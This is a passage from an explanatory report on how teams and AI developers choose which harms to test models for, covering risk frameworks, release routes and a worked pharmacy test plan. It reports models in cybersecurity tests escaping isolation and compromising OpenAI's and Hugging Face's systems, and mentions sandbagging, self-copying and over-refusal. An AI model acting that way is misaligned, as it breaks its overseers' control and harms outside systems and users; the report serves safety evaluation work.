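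A minimum number of prompts for each severe harm can also use up the whole budget. Twenty severe harms at 300 prompts each would take all 6,000. Cutting the minimum to 20 prompts would leave room for other harms but weaken the tests, because 20 good replies in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The company would do better to rely on the developer's results for harms that its setting doesn't affect, or to remove a feature that creates several severe harms at once.

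Goh and colleagues similarly say that a test set need not have the same number of prompts for every risk, since the differences may reflect how common and severe the risks are, but they warn against too much imbalance.

In its safeguards work, Anthropic also considers both the likelihood and the scale of misuse, but without a formula. It looks at five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. It uses this framework to structure its thinking and does not assign formal grades. This avoids the false precision of multiplying rough ratings, but makes it harder for outsiders to check why one harm was put before another.

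Anthropic's November 2026 guidance defines a safety evaluation in terms of both the severity and the likelihood of harm, but in that definition likelihood means only how much the model's response changes the chance of harm. A model could respond very badly to a type of request that nobody ever makes, so a team also needs to know how common each type of request is.

### Suicidal users of a general chatbot

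Suicide risk among users is a good test case for these positions because the harm is severe and, although rare in any one conversation, common across a large service. OpenAI estimated that signs of suicidal intent appeared in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages and in the conversations of 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people.

If a team tests the most likely harms first, its choice would depend on whether it counts messages or users. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the team would drop the subject if it counted messages (1 in 2,000) but test it if it counted weekly users (1 in 667). Only some of these users will receive a harmful reply, so a team that counted harmful replies per message would be even more likely to drop the subject.

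A team that tests only for observed harms would still include self-harm, because it is in GovTech's taxonomy and OpenAI has measured how often the subject comes up. But a small company launching a companion chatbot has no figures of its own and may not have a classifier to produce them. Until it has something better, it should use OpenAI's estimate rather than treat the harm as unmeasured.

Whether a team that puts the most severe harms first will test for those that kill one person at a time depends on its severity scale. The scale that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from the National Health Service puts a single death at the highest level. The researchers in the Delphi study were comparing dangers to whole societies, so they rated 1 to 99 casualties as "substantial", the middle of five levels. A chatbot company that used the Delphi scale and tested only for harms in the top two levels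 would leave out suicide.

Under the combined rule, suicide gets a minimum test because of its severity and a large share of the remaining effort because of its expected harm. It needs both, because the minimum test alone can miss a failure that affects many people. If the chatbot gives a dangerous reply to one in 1,000 suicidal users, and 1.2 million such users talk to it each week, 1,200 people a week get a dangerous reply. A minimum test of 300 prompts would have a 74% chance of finding no failures. With 3,000 prompts, that chance falls to about 5%.

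Some of the extra prompts should test whether the model refuses too often. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends counting both harm and over-refusal as failures. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned suicide would do very well on a test that checked only whether it described a method, but it would cut off more than a million people a week.

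### Disagreements about facts and about values

A team can find out whether a disagreement is about facts by asking whether it would remain if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose one set of tests would certainly prevent one death, and another would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Each set prevents one death on average. Someone who prefers the second set thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and more data will not settle whether they are right.

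Much of the dispute between Cohere and its critics is factual. They disagree about whether a model gives an attacker more help than the internet does, which researchers can study by comparing people who use each. Cohere could also investigate whether customers' controls stop misuse by working with customers who agree to share their records. Researchers need better methods to answer other factual questions. Cotra points out, for example, that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

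A team has to make value judgments when it compares different kinds of harm. The Delphi researchers ask how many deaths would be equivalent to the systematic suppression of voters, and do not claim to know the answer. Goh and colleagues include consequences for the organisation among their reasons for urgency, while Domino and Weedon would start from people's rights. Two teams could agree on every probability and still produce different lists because one gives more weight to lawsuits and the other to the people harmed.

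Teams can often narrow a dispute about values by calculating where the ranking of harms would change. Suppose a housing association expects its chatbot to cause 1,000 late repairs a year, along with a 1 in 5 chance of one death from carbon monoxide. The two have equal expected harm if a death is as bad as 5,000 late repairs. The association only has to decide whether a death is worse than that, without agreeing on an exact value for a life, and most of its tenants would probably say that it is.

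## Choosing harms for general-purpose models

A housing association knows what its chatbot is for, but the developer of the underlying model can't describe every setting where the model will be used. When the developer runs its tests, most of the companies that will build on the model haven't decided what to build, so the developer has to find harms in other ways.

The developer of a general-purpose model can start from what the model is able to do. If a model can break into well-protected software, someone could use it to attack a hospital, whatever the developer's customers intend to use it for. The developer can also look at how people use its earlier models and its competitors' models. It also chooses how to release the model, which is one part of the setting.

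### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most advanced models on the market. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

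Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Every developer that signs it has to assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model helps someone cause an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to develop.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
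- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The developer also has to look for other systemic risks. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including public mental health, discrimination, privacy and intimate images made without consent. The developer considers incidents, near misses and information about similar models, and can interview experts or consult the public.

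It then decides which candidates are systemic. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The case for calling a risk systemic is stronger if the harm would happen quickly, be hard to reverse or set off other harms, or if a few people could cause disproportionate damage.

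These conditions exclude many harms that the five areas include. For example, encouraging users' delusions could be a harm specific to advanced capabilities if newer models are more persuasive over long conversations, and a popular model would spread it widely. Giving wrong advice about blood thinners would probably fail these conditions, even if it injured more people, because older models make such mistakes too.

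The developer makes this judgement itself, which leaves room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. But it has to report its assessment to the EU's AI Office and justify accepting the remaining risks. For each of the four named risks, it must also define measurable risk levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached. It can use different criteria for other systemic risks if such levels are unsuitable.

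The Code also requires a developer to test its model in settings that match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. The developer must consider products that it is planning or considering, as well as known products built on similar models, unless it can exclude a similar use of its own model. If a competitor's model already runs in an assistant that controls a web browser, the developer should test its own model with a browser, even if no customer has asked for one. The Code requires open-ended testing as well, to find behaviour that nobody predicted.

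CSET considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't change the threshold, many companies whose models are far from the most advanced may have to assess the four risks or contest the presumption.

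### How OpenAI admits a risk category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for a "Tracked Category", a type of capability that the company measures at every release the framework covers. The table illustrates how the criteria might apply to biological weapons, which OpenAI tracks, and to wrong advice about medicines, which it doesn't.

| Criterion | What has to be true | A novice makes a known biological weapon | A chatbot gives wrong advice about medicines |
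|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Yes | Clear for one injury, less so for thousands |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for harm | Yes, through proxies such as laboratory questions | Yes, a pharmacist can mark the answers |
| Severe | Thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | Only if many separate injuries count together |
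| Net new | The harm was not possible in this form, at this scale or at this cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the model helps more than a search engine | Probably not, since websites already gave wrong advice |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once it starts | Yes | No, the developer can correct the model before it misleads more people |

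The three tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In each category, a model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger.

The measurability criterion is awkward because a danger can be serious even when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI deals with this through "Research Categories", for which it is still developing tests and explanations of how the harm would occur. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI mostly promises research on these, but some findings also affect a release. For example, if a model can undermine its safeguards and has reached a High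 threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI has to show that the safeguards would still work.

#### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the EU Code and a Californian law. It covers all four of the EU's named risks and sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. For example, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage counts as severe. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two lists of risks, with different definitions of severe harm.

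Naming manipulation as a risk is different from testing for it. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The 2026 framework includes manipulation but has no defined levels for it, and leaves it mainly to monitoring after release. A practical reason for this is that a persuasive post about a new road looks much the same whether it comes from one resident or from a network of fake accounts, so a test of single replies would miss the difference. But a developer can test whether its model will write 500 versions of the post in the voices of different residents.

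In August 2026, OpenAI announced a larger revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It would extend its approach beyond the existing Preparedness Framework and bring together safeguards for training and deployment, but keep using the old thresholds in the meantime. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that threshold. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said a framework for the new practices was still in preparation.

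### Agreement among developers' lists

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 developers in December 2025. The table compares two of these policies with the EU Code and OpenAI's frameworks. Anthropic's row shows version 2.2 of its policy, the last before the 2026 changes.

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | AI research and control of AI |
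|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Loss of control, including through self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical (nuclear and radiological under research) | Yes | No | Self-improvement (self-copying and undermining safeguards under research) |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN | Yes | Yes, without defined levels | Loss of control |
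| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research, misalignment |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN | Yes | No | Automated AI research |

Google DeepMind chooses its tests by working backwards from severe harms. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such a harm, then defines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

Some companies depart from this pattern. NVIDIA's policy covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's concentrates on harms in business settings. The other companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies read each other's policies. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria. The companies' lists would look just as consistent if they had all overlooked the same danger.

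### The release route as a setting

Developers of general-purpose models can't foresee every use, but they know how people will access their models. The method of access affects which safeguards will be in place and what developers can do if something goes wrong.

| Route | What the developer controls | Harms that become more important | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Filters, accounts, monitoring and withdrawal | Misuse by strangers, and mistakes that reach many people | The finished service, including attempts to get past its filters |
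| Downloadable weights | Very little after release | Anything the model can do once its safeguards are gone | A version that testers have trained to comply with harmful requests |
| Use inside the company | Almost everything, but the model may have wide access | Sabotage, leaks and break-ins by the model itself | The model with the tools and permissions that staff give it |

#### Access through a service

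A developer that runs the model on its own computers can block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can also start with a few vetted users and expand access gradually, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. A filter that stops 99% of requests for malware is useful here because the attacker can't remove it, and repeated attempts may get the account closed.

The number of users matters too, and the Code treats it as a possible source of systemic risk.

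#### Downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further, including to stop it from refusing requests. The developer can't recall the copies. A refusal rate measured before release is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a determined attacker would not use the version that was tested.

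Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to measure the worst case by training one of them, as an attacker might, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, and the company released the weights. The result depended on how good the researchers were at training the model for harm, and it can't show what people will be able to do later with better methods, when the weights will still be available.

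Releasing a model's weights also undermines any plan that relies on monitoring. OpenAI addresses manipulation largely by monitoring after release, which is possible on its own service but not when the model runs on someone else's computer. A developer that publishes weights would need to test for manipulation beforehand or accept that it may never learn how often it happens.

Theft can turn a closed model into a downloadable one. The Code therefore requires signatories to protect the weights until they publish or delete them, except when a more capable model is already available to download. A developer that cannot rule out theft should run at least some of the tests it would run on an open-weight model on its closed models too.

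#### Use inside the company

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. They may let it write code, run experiments or help monitor other models. Staff are unlikely to ask it for a bomb recipe, but the model may have access to systems that no customer could reach.

The Preparedness Framework shows how one capability can lead to different harms depending on where a model is used. If a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before public release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It requires the misalignment safeguards partly because a model with that capability could get past the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

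The newer Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 treats internal and external use separately. Separating them is sensible because evidence that filters stop malicious customers would be of little use in assessing a coding agent that works inside the company without those filters.

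### Testing as a setting

A developer must consider the setting before release, because testing can itself cause harm. Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, and something similar happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to see everything the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

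A good test of dangerous capabilities makes such an accident more likely. The Code requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities and match the skills of the attackers they are worried about, which can mean giving the model tools and further training. Testers may also need to turn off safeguards. The model they test can then be the most dangerous version anyone runs before release, and its abilities are still unknown.

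The record used to describe a product can also describe a test. For OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, the field for affected non-users should have included anyone whose systems the models could reach if the isolation failed. The field for surrounding safeguards should have stated whether anyone had tried to break the isolation. A team should test the isolation before it tests the model, and assume that the new model is better at escaping than the last one.

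After the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and gradually restored the work under stricter isolation. OpenAI had not previously monitored every run in which a model used tools. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with containment as the main safeguard during research.

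### How well developers explain their choices

Outsiders can judge a developer's choice of harms only if the developer explains it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

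| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks typically named categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but had no process for identifying other risks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A company that promises to avoid "severe" harm without defining it can decide after the tests whether a result counts as severe.

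A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54% overall, three times the median, so better explanations were possible at the time, at least for individual elements. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. The EU Code requires signatories to log what they change and why, which should make unexplained weakening easier to spot, although they have to give the full framework only to the AI Office.

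The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also involve subjective judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of the assessors. Cohere's low score partly reflects its decision to leave out catastrophic risks, which the assessment was designed to examine. The score does not show that Cohere chose the wrong harms for its business customers. The assessment predates OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the start of EU enforcement, so companies' current documents could score differently.

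### Dividing the work between developer and builder

Some tests need to be done only once, by the model's developer. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and a version of the model without safeguards. A company building a recipe assistant has none of these, and 5,000 companies repeating the test would learn little more than the developer did. The developer should also test general tendencies that affect most products, such as how readily the model deceives people or refuses harmless requests.

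Only the builder can test the finished application, with its documents, instructions, tools and users. The builder should also repeat any of the developer's tests whose results could be changed by something it has added, such as an archive of chemistry papers. Connecting a recipe assistant to a shopping website is no reason to repeat the pathogen tests.

Each side needs information from the other.

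| Subject | What the developer should tell the builder | What the builder should tell the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which harms it tested for and which it left out | What the application is for and who uses it |
| Conditions | The languages, tools and length of conversation in its tests | The languages, tools and documents in the application |
| Safeguards | Results with and without filters | Which filters it has switched off or replaced |
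| Changes | When a new version will replace the old one | When the application gets a new tool or use |
| Failures | Weaknesses that remain after training | Incidents and near misses, including those it has fixed |

The list of harms that were not tested may be the most useful part of a developer's document for a builder. A document with 40 good results can give the impression that the developer tested everything. If it also stated that nobody had tested advice about medicines in Tamil, a pharmacy with Tamil-speaking customers would know to spend money testing that advice.

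The Code encourages developers to cooperate with the companies that build on their models, and suggests agreements for sharing information. It also requires developers to monitor a model in the applications they provide themselves. For other companies' applications, developers depend heavily on what those companies report. Those companies may hesitate to report failures, particularly to a developer that sells a competing product. A contract could limit the developer's use of such reports to safety work.

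#### Harms that neither side tests for

Some harms are too rare for any one builder to notice. Suppose 5,000 companies build on the same model, each has 10,000 conversations a month, and one conversation in two million leads to a serious injury. Each company would see a case about once in 17 years, even though there would be about 300 a year across all of them. Only someone who receives reports from many builders could find the pattern, and that is usually the model's developer.

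Some gaps in testing arise when a model's developer and the builder of a product that uses it each assume that the other has done the test. The developer may test a new version of the model in general use, while the builder relies on tests it ran on the old version. If the new version is more likely to guess when a document is missing, neither will have tested for the resulting mistakes. The same can happen after fine-tuning.

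Harm can also result when someone combines actions that are acceptable in each product separately. A fraudster might use one company's assistant to research a victim, another's to write a friendly letter and a third's to translate it. Each company would see an ordinary request. The model's developer might be able to connect the requests, but only if it can see the conversations and knows they come from the same person.

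OpenAI's proposals for cybersecurity call on governments to require developers, companies that host models, those that deploy them, and users each to secure the systems they control. The same principle could help assign testing, by making whoever can change the cause of a harm responsible for testing for it. If two companies each control one of the causes, as when a document is missing and the model guesses, their contract should name one company to run the test.

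### Whether lists of catastrophes crowd out everyday harms

Critics such as Domino and Weedon, who worry that a focus on catastrophes draws attention away from present harms, can point to developers' lists of harms as a concrete example. For each category it tracks, OpenAI runs regular tests, sets written thresholds and commits to holding back a model until its safeguards are good enough. Its bar for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a chatbot that contributed to 500 suicides would fall below it. The newer framework has a lower bar of 50 deaths, but they must occur in a single incident, and suicides usually happen one at a time.

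OpenAI replies in the Preparedness Framework that its wider safety work covers many harms below the bar, and that a high bar gives the most severe risks the attention they deserve. The company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests in 2025, which is evidence for the first claim. The division of work is another reason to keep a separate list of catastrophic risks, because most builders can't run those tests themselves.

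Testing for catastrophic harms and testing for everyday harms compete for money, computing power and the attention of whoever approves the release. A developer could show how much one reduces the other by publishing how much of these resources it devotes to each. The two don't always compete for staff, since a virologist who writes questions about pathogens would not otherwise be grading conversations about grief.

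The objection is therefore a good reason to make firmer commitments about everyday risks, but it gives little reason to shorten the list of catastrophic ones. A developer could publish a second list of harms, such as wrong medical advice, emotional dependence and discrimination, and state for each the test, the worst acceptable result and what happens if the model does worse. Otherwise the developer can release a model despite a bad result on any of these harms without breaking a promise.

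## A worked example from setting to test plan

Suppose the pharmacy chain from the discussion of taxonomies is about to launch its website assistant, which answers customers' questions about medicines. The chain expects 200,000 conversations a month, and its team has time to test thoroughly for two harms before the launch. The chain and its figures are invented, so a real company would need its own estimates.

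### The setting record

The team starts by filling in the ten fields of the setting record.

| Field | Entry (illustrative) | What it means for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers use the answers to choose a medicine, decide how much to take or decide whether to see a doctor | A wrong answer can injure someone the same day |
| Users | Anyone over 13, including many people over 70; logging in is optional | Testers can't assume a healthy adult |
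| People affected who are not users | Children and elderly parents who take what the user gives them | They never see the assistant's warnings |
| Subject matter | Medicines, prescriptions and symptoms | Some customers will describe an emergency |
| Languages | English, with Tamil in 8% of conversations | Every test needs cases in Tamil |
| Actions without approval | None, because it only writes replies | It can't sell anyone anything |
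| Tools and data | Product leaflets, and the prescription record of a customer who logs in | It could show a record to the wrong person |
| Surrounding safeguards | A filter for abusive language, and a button that calls a pharmacist from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | Nobody can step in at night |
| Number of uses | 200,000 conversations a month | A failure in 1 in 200,000 happens about once a month |
| How errors are caught | Customers can complain, but nobody follows up with those who don't | The chain may never learn of a missed emergency |

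*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night. The pharmacist's hours therefore matter, because the button would be out of service when many worried customers are typing.

### The candidate list

The team draws on taxonomies, incident reports and its own pharmacists, and uses research on medicines to make the entries specific. For example, *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) notes that overdosing causes preventable drug reactions in older patients, especially those with impaired kidneys.

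An answer can also be dangerous because of what it omits. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* found critical safety omissions in 9% of answers, particularly missing warnings about medicines with known risks in pregnancy. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the finding is a good reason to count a missing warning as a failure. The team therefore defines a wrong dose to include any dose of a medicine the customer shouldn't take, such as ibuprofen for the man on warfarin.

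The list has nine entries:

- **Wrong dose:** a customer gets a dose that is unsafe for the person who will take it.
- **Missed emergency:** a customer describes an emergency, and the assistant doesn't tell them to get emergency care at once.
- **Private data disclosed:** the assistant reveals someone's prescriptions to another person.
- **Insensitive reply:** a customer asks about bleeding after a miscarriage and gets a cheerful product recommendation.
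- **Needless refusal:** the assistant won't answer an ordinary question, so the customer guesses.
- **Help with misuse:** the assistant explains how to get more codeine than a pharmacist would sell.
- **Hateful content:** the assistant insults a group of people.
- **Weapons advice:** the assistant helps someone make a poison or an explosive.
- **Lost contact with pharmacists:** customers stop visiting, so nobody notices that they look ill.

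Poor answers in Tamil don't get their own entry, because they would show up as wrong doses or missed emergencies.

### Three rules, three pairs of harms

The team scores four of the harms in detail. For each, the rate is how often the assistant fails, and the severity is an average over the possible outcomes.

| Harm | Rate per conversation | Severity | Cases a month | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
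| Missed emergency | 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Wrong dose | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Private data disclosed | 1 in 50,000 | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| Insensitive reply | 1 in 500 | 1 | 400 | 400 |

With room for only two harms, the choice depends on the ranking rule.

| Ranking rule | Harms the team would test for | Share of total expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Missed emergency, wrong dose | 85% |
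| Severity alone | Missed emergency, private data disclosed | 71% |
| Likelihood alone | Insensitive reply, wrong dose | 29% |

The expected-harm rule necessarily scores highest in the last column, because that column measures expected harm. The column is still useful for showing how much the likelihood rule misses here. That rule replaces the missed emergency (61% of the total) with the insensitive reply (5%).

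The team chooses to test for missed emergencies and wrong doses, then checks how wrong its estimates would have to be to change that choice. Missed emergencies would stay on the list even if their rate were only a fifth of the estimate. The choice of wrong doses is less certain, because disclosure of private data would replace them if it happened in more than 1 in 20,000 conversations. That is only two and a half times the estimated rate, and a guess can easily be off by that much.

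The team disconnects the prescription records for the launch instead of arguing about the estimate. Disconnecting them removes most of the privacy risk without any testing, but the assistant can no longer look up whether a customer takes warfarin, so it has to ask. This may make wrong doses more common, which is another reason to test for them.

### The rule of three

The team now has to decide how many test conversations it needs. Suppose it runs n independent trials, and each has the same probability p of failure. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

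(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, all n trials would pass less than 5% of the time.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons who were reporting perfect safety records for keyhole operations. None of the published series they examined included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. They recommend the rule for more than 30 trials, although it is close even for 20, giving 15% when the exact answer is 14%.

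For the pharmacy, showing directly that the assistant misses an emergency in fewer than 1 in 200,000 conversations would take 3 × 200,000 = 600,000 test conversations without a miss, equal to three months of expected traffic. Grading them at two minutes each would take a pharmacist 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. Nearly all that time would be spent on conversations with no emergency, such as those about hay fever or vitamins.

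### Testing only on emergencies

The team can save most of this work by splitting the rate into two parts:

rate of missed emergencies = share of conversations that are emergencies × share of emergencies missed

Suppose emergencies arise in 1 in 2,000 conversations, or 100 a month. If the assistant misses no more than 1 in 100 of them, missed emergencies occur in at most 1/2,000 × 1/100 = 1/200,000 of all conversations. The team only has to test the miss rate, which by the rule of three takes 3 × 100 = 300 emergency test cases with no misses.

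Completing 300 trials without a failure is a strict target. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools for deciding how urgently people need care underestimated the urgency in 2% to 17% of cases. Those figures include less serious cases, so they aren't directly comparable with a rate of missed emergencies. But an assistant that missed 2% of emergencies would have only a 0.2% chance of passing, and even one that missed 1 in 1,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

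Even if the test found no failures, the assistant could still miss about 12 emergencies a year. The chain's managers and clinicians would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and they should compare it with what customers would do without the assistant.

#### What the 300 trials assume

The calculation assumes the share of emergencies is known. Suppose the team estimates it by reading 20,000 old messages to the help desk and finds ten emergencies. That gives 1 in 2,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 1,100. At 1 in 1,100, the same assistant could miss nearly two emergencies a month. People may also tell a chatbot things they wouldn't email to a help desk.

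The test cases must also be at least as hard as real emergencies. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of what failure-free tests can establish about AI agents, calls a similar requirement the "transport assumption" and notes that the test itself does not check whether it holds.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. The study tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers, on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). The product recognised the urgency in all 128 responses. A team that tested only these cases could have used the rule of three to put the miss rate below 2.3%. But in a case of worsening asthma, the product underestimated the urgency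 in 28 of 32 responses. In some of them, it mentioned the signs of failing breathing and then gave reasons to discount them. The pharmacy therefore needs to test emergencies that build up gradually as well as obvious ones.

Customers may also play down their symptoms. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots with simulated users. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, but withdrew their advice when the user made light of the symptoms without adding medical information. In a version for Kenya, the advice initially held in only two of nine such scenarios, but held in all nine after the developers made changes. The pharmacy should include similar conversations in its tests and count withdrawn advice as a miss.

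Three hundred wordings of ten emergencies provide much less evidence than 300 different emergencies, because an assistant that misunderstands one case is likely to fail on most of its wordings. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 misses in 415 trials, or 5.5%. If all the trials had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would have been roughly 4% to 8%. The trials reused a small set of cases and chatbots, so the paper's interval is much wider, from 1.8% to 15.9%.

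The pharmacy can't write 300 entirely unrelated emergencies, but it can vary the condition, the patient, the language and how the symptoms are mentioned. It should also report results for each type of emergency. If 30 of the cases are about asthma and all pass, the upper limit on the failure rate for asthma alone is about 10%.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, 300 trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 2%.

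### Checking whether an existing benchmark fits

Writing 300 emergencies is expensive, so the team looks for an existing benchmark to use instead. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance on choosing benchmarks. According to the guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they look at benchmarks, and state what the definition leaves out. They should then document what each benchmark is described as measuring, read some of its test items, and check whether it measures what they defined or only something related.

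The pharmacy wants to know whether its assistant, when a customer describes an emergency, tells them to get emergency care immediately. CARE-Bench looks promising because it tests what chatbots advise patients to do next. The table applies the network's checks to CARE-Bench.

| Check | What the team finds in CARE-Bench |
|---|---|
| What does it measure? | Whether a reply asks for more information or recommends self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care |
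| Is this the chosen harm? | Only partly: "urgent" covers both same-day and emergency care, so "see a doctor today" could pass when the patient needs an ambulance |
| Does the format match real use? | Fairly well: patients reveal information in up to three stages, but the model doesn't see its own earlier replies |
| Is the difficulty right? | Yes: with a short instruction to be brief and safe, the best of 11 models scored 63.4 out of 100 on the main measure, so there is room to tell models apart |
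| Are there enough cases? | No: the held-out test has 51 urgent items, so a clean result would give a limit of about 6% |
| Could a model have trained on the answers? | Possibly: half the held-out test is public, and the rest requires an access agreement |
| Who grades the replies? | GPT-5.5 sorts them into the four categories, and people audited 120 of its decisions |

CARE-Bench is useful for testing a related weakness, failing to ask for more information, but it can't replace the pharmacy's own emergency cases. Only 33.5% of the prompted replies asked for more information when that was the right step. A pharmacist would usually ask who the medicine is for before recommending a dose, and the assistant should too.

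A well-known benchmark may be harder to match to a harm than a small one. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and grading rules written by doctors. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealthBench-Psych* that HealthBench doesn't label conversations by medical topic, so a high total score can't show that a model is good at any one topic. They had a model pick out conversations that might concern mental health, then mixed in 150 it had rejected to estimate how many it had missed. Three clinicians reviewed them all without seeing the model's labels. The final subset has 610 conversations, 69 of them mainly about psychiatric medication. The pharmacy could use the same method to pick out questions about medicines.

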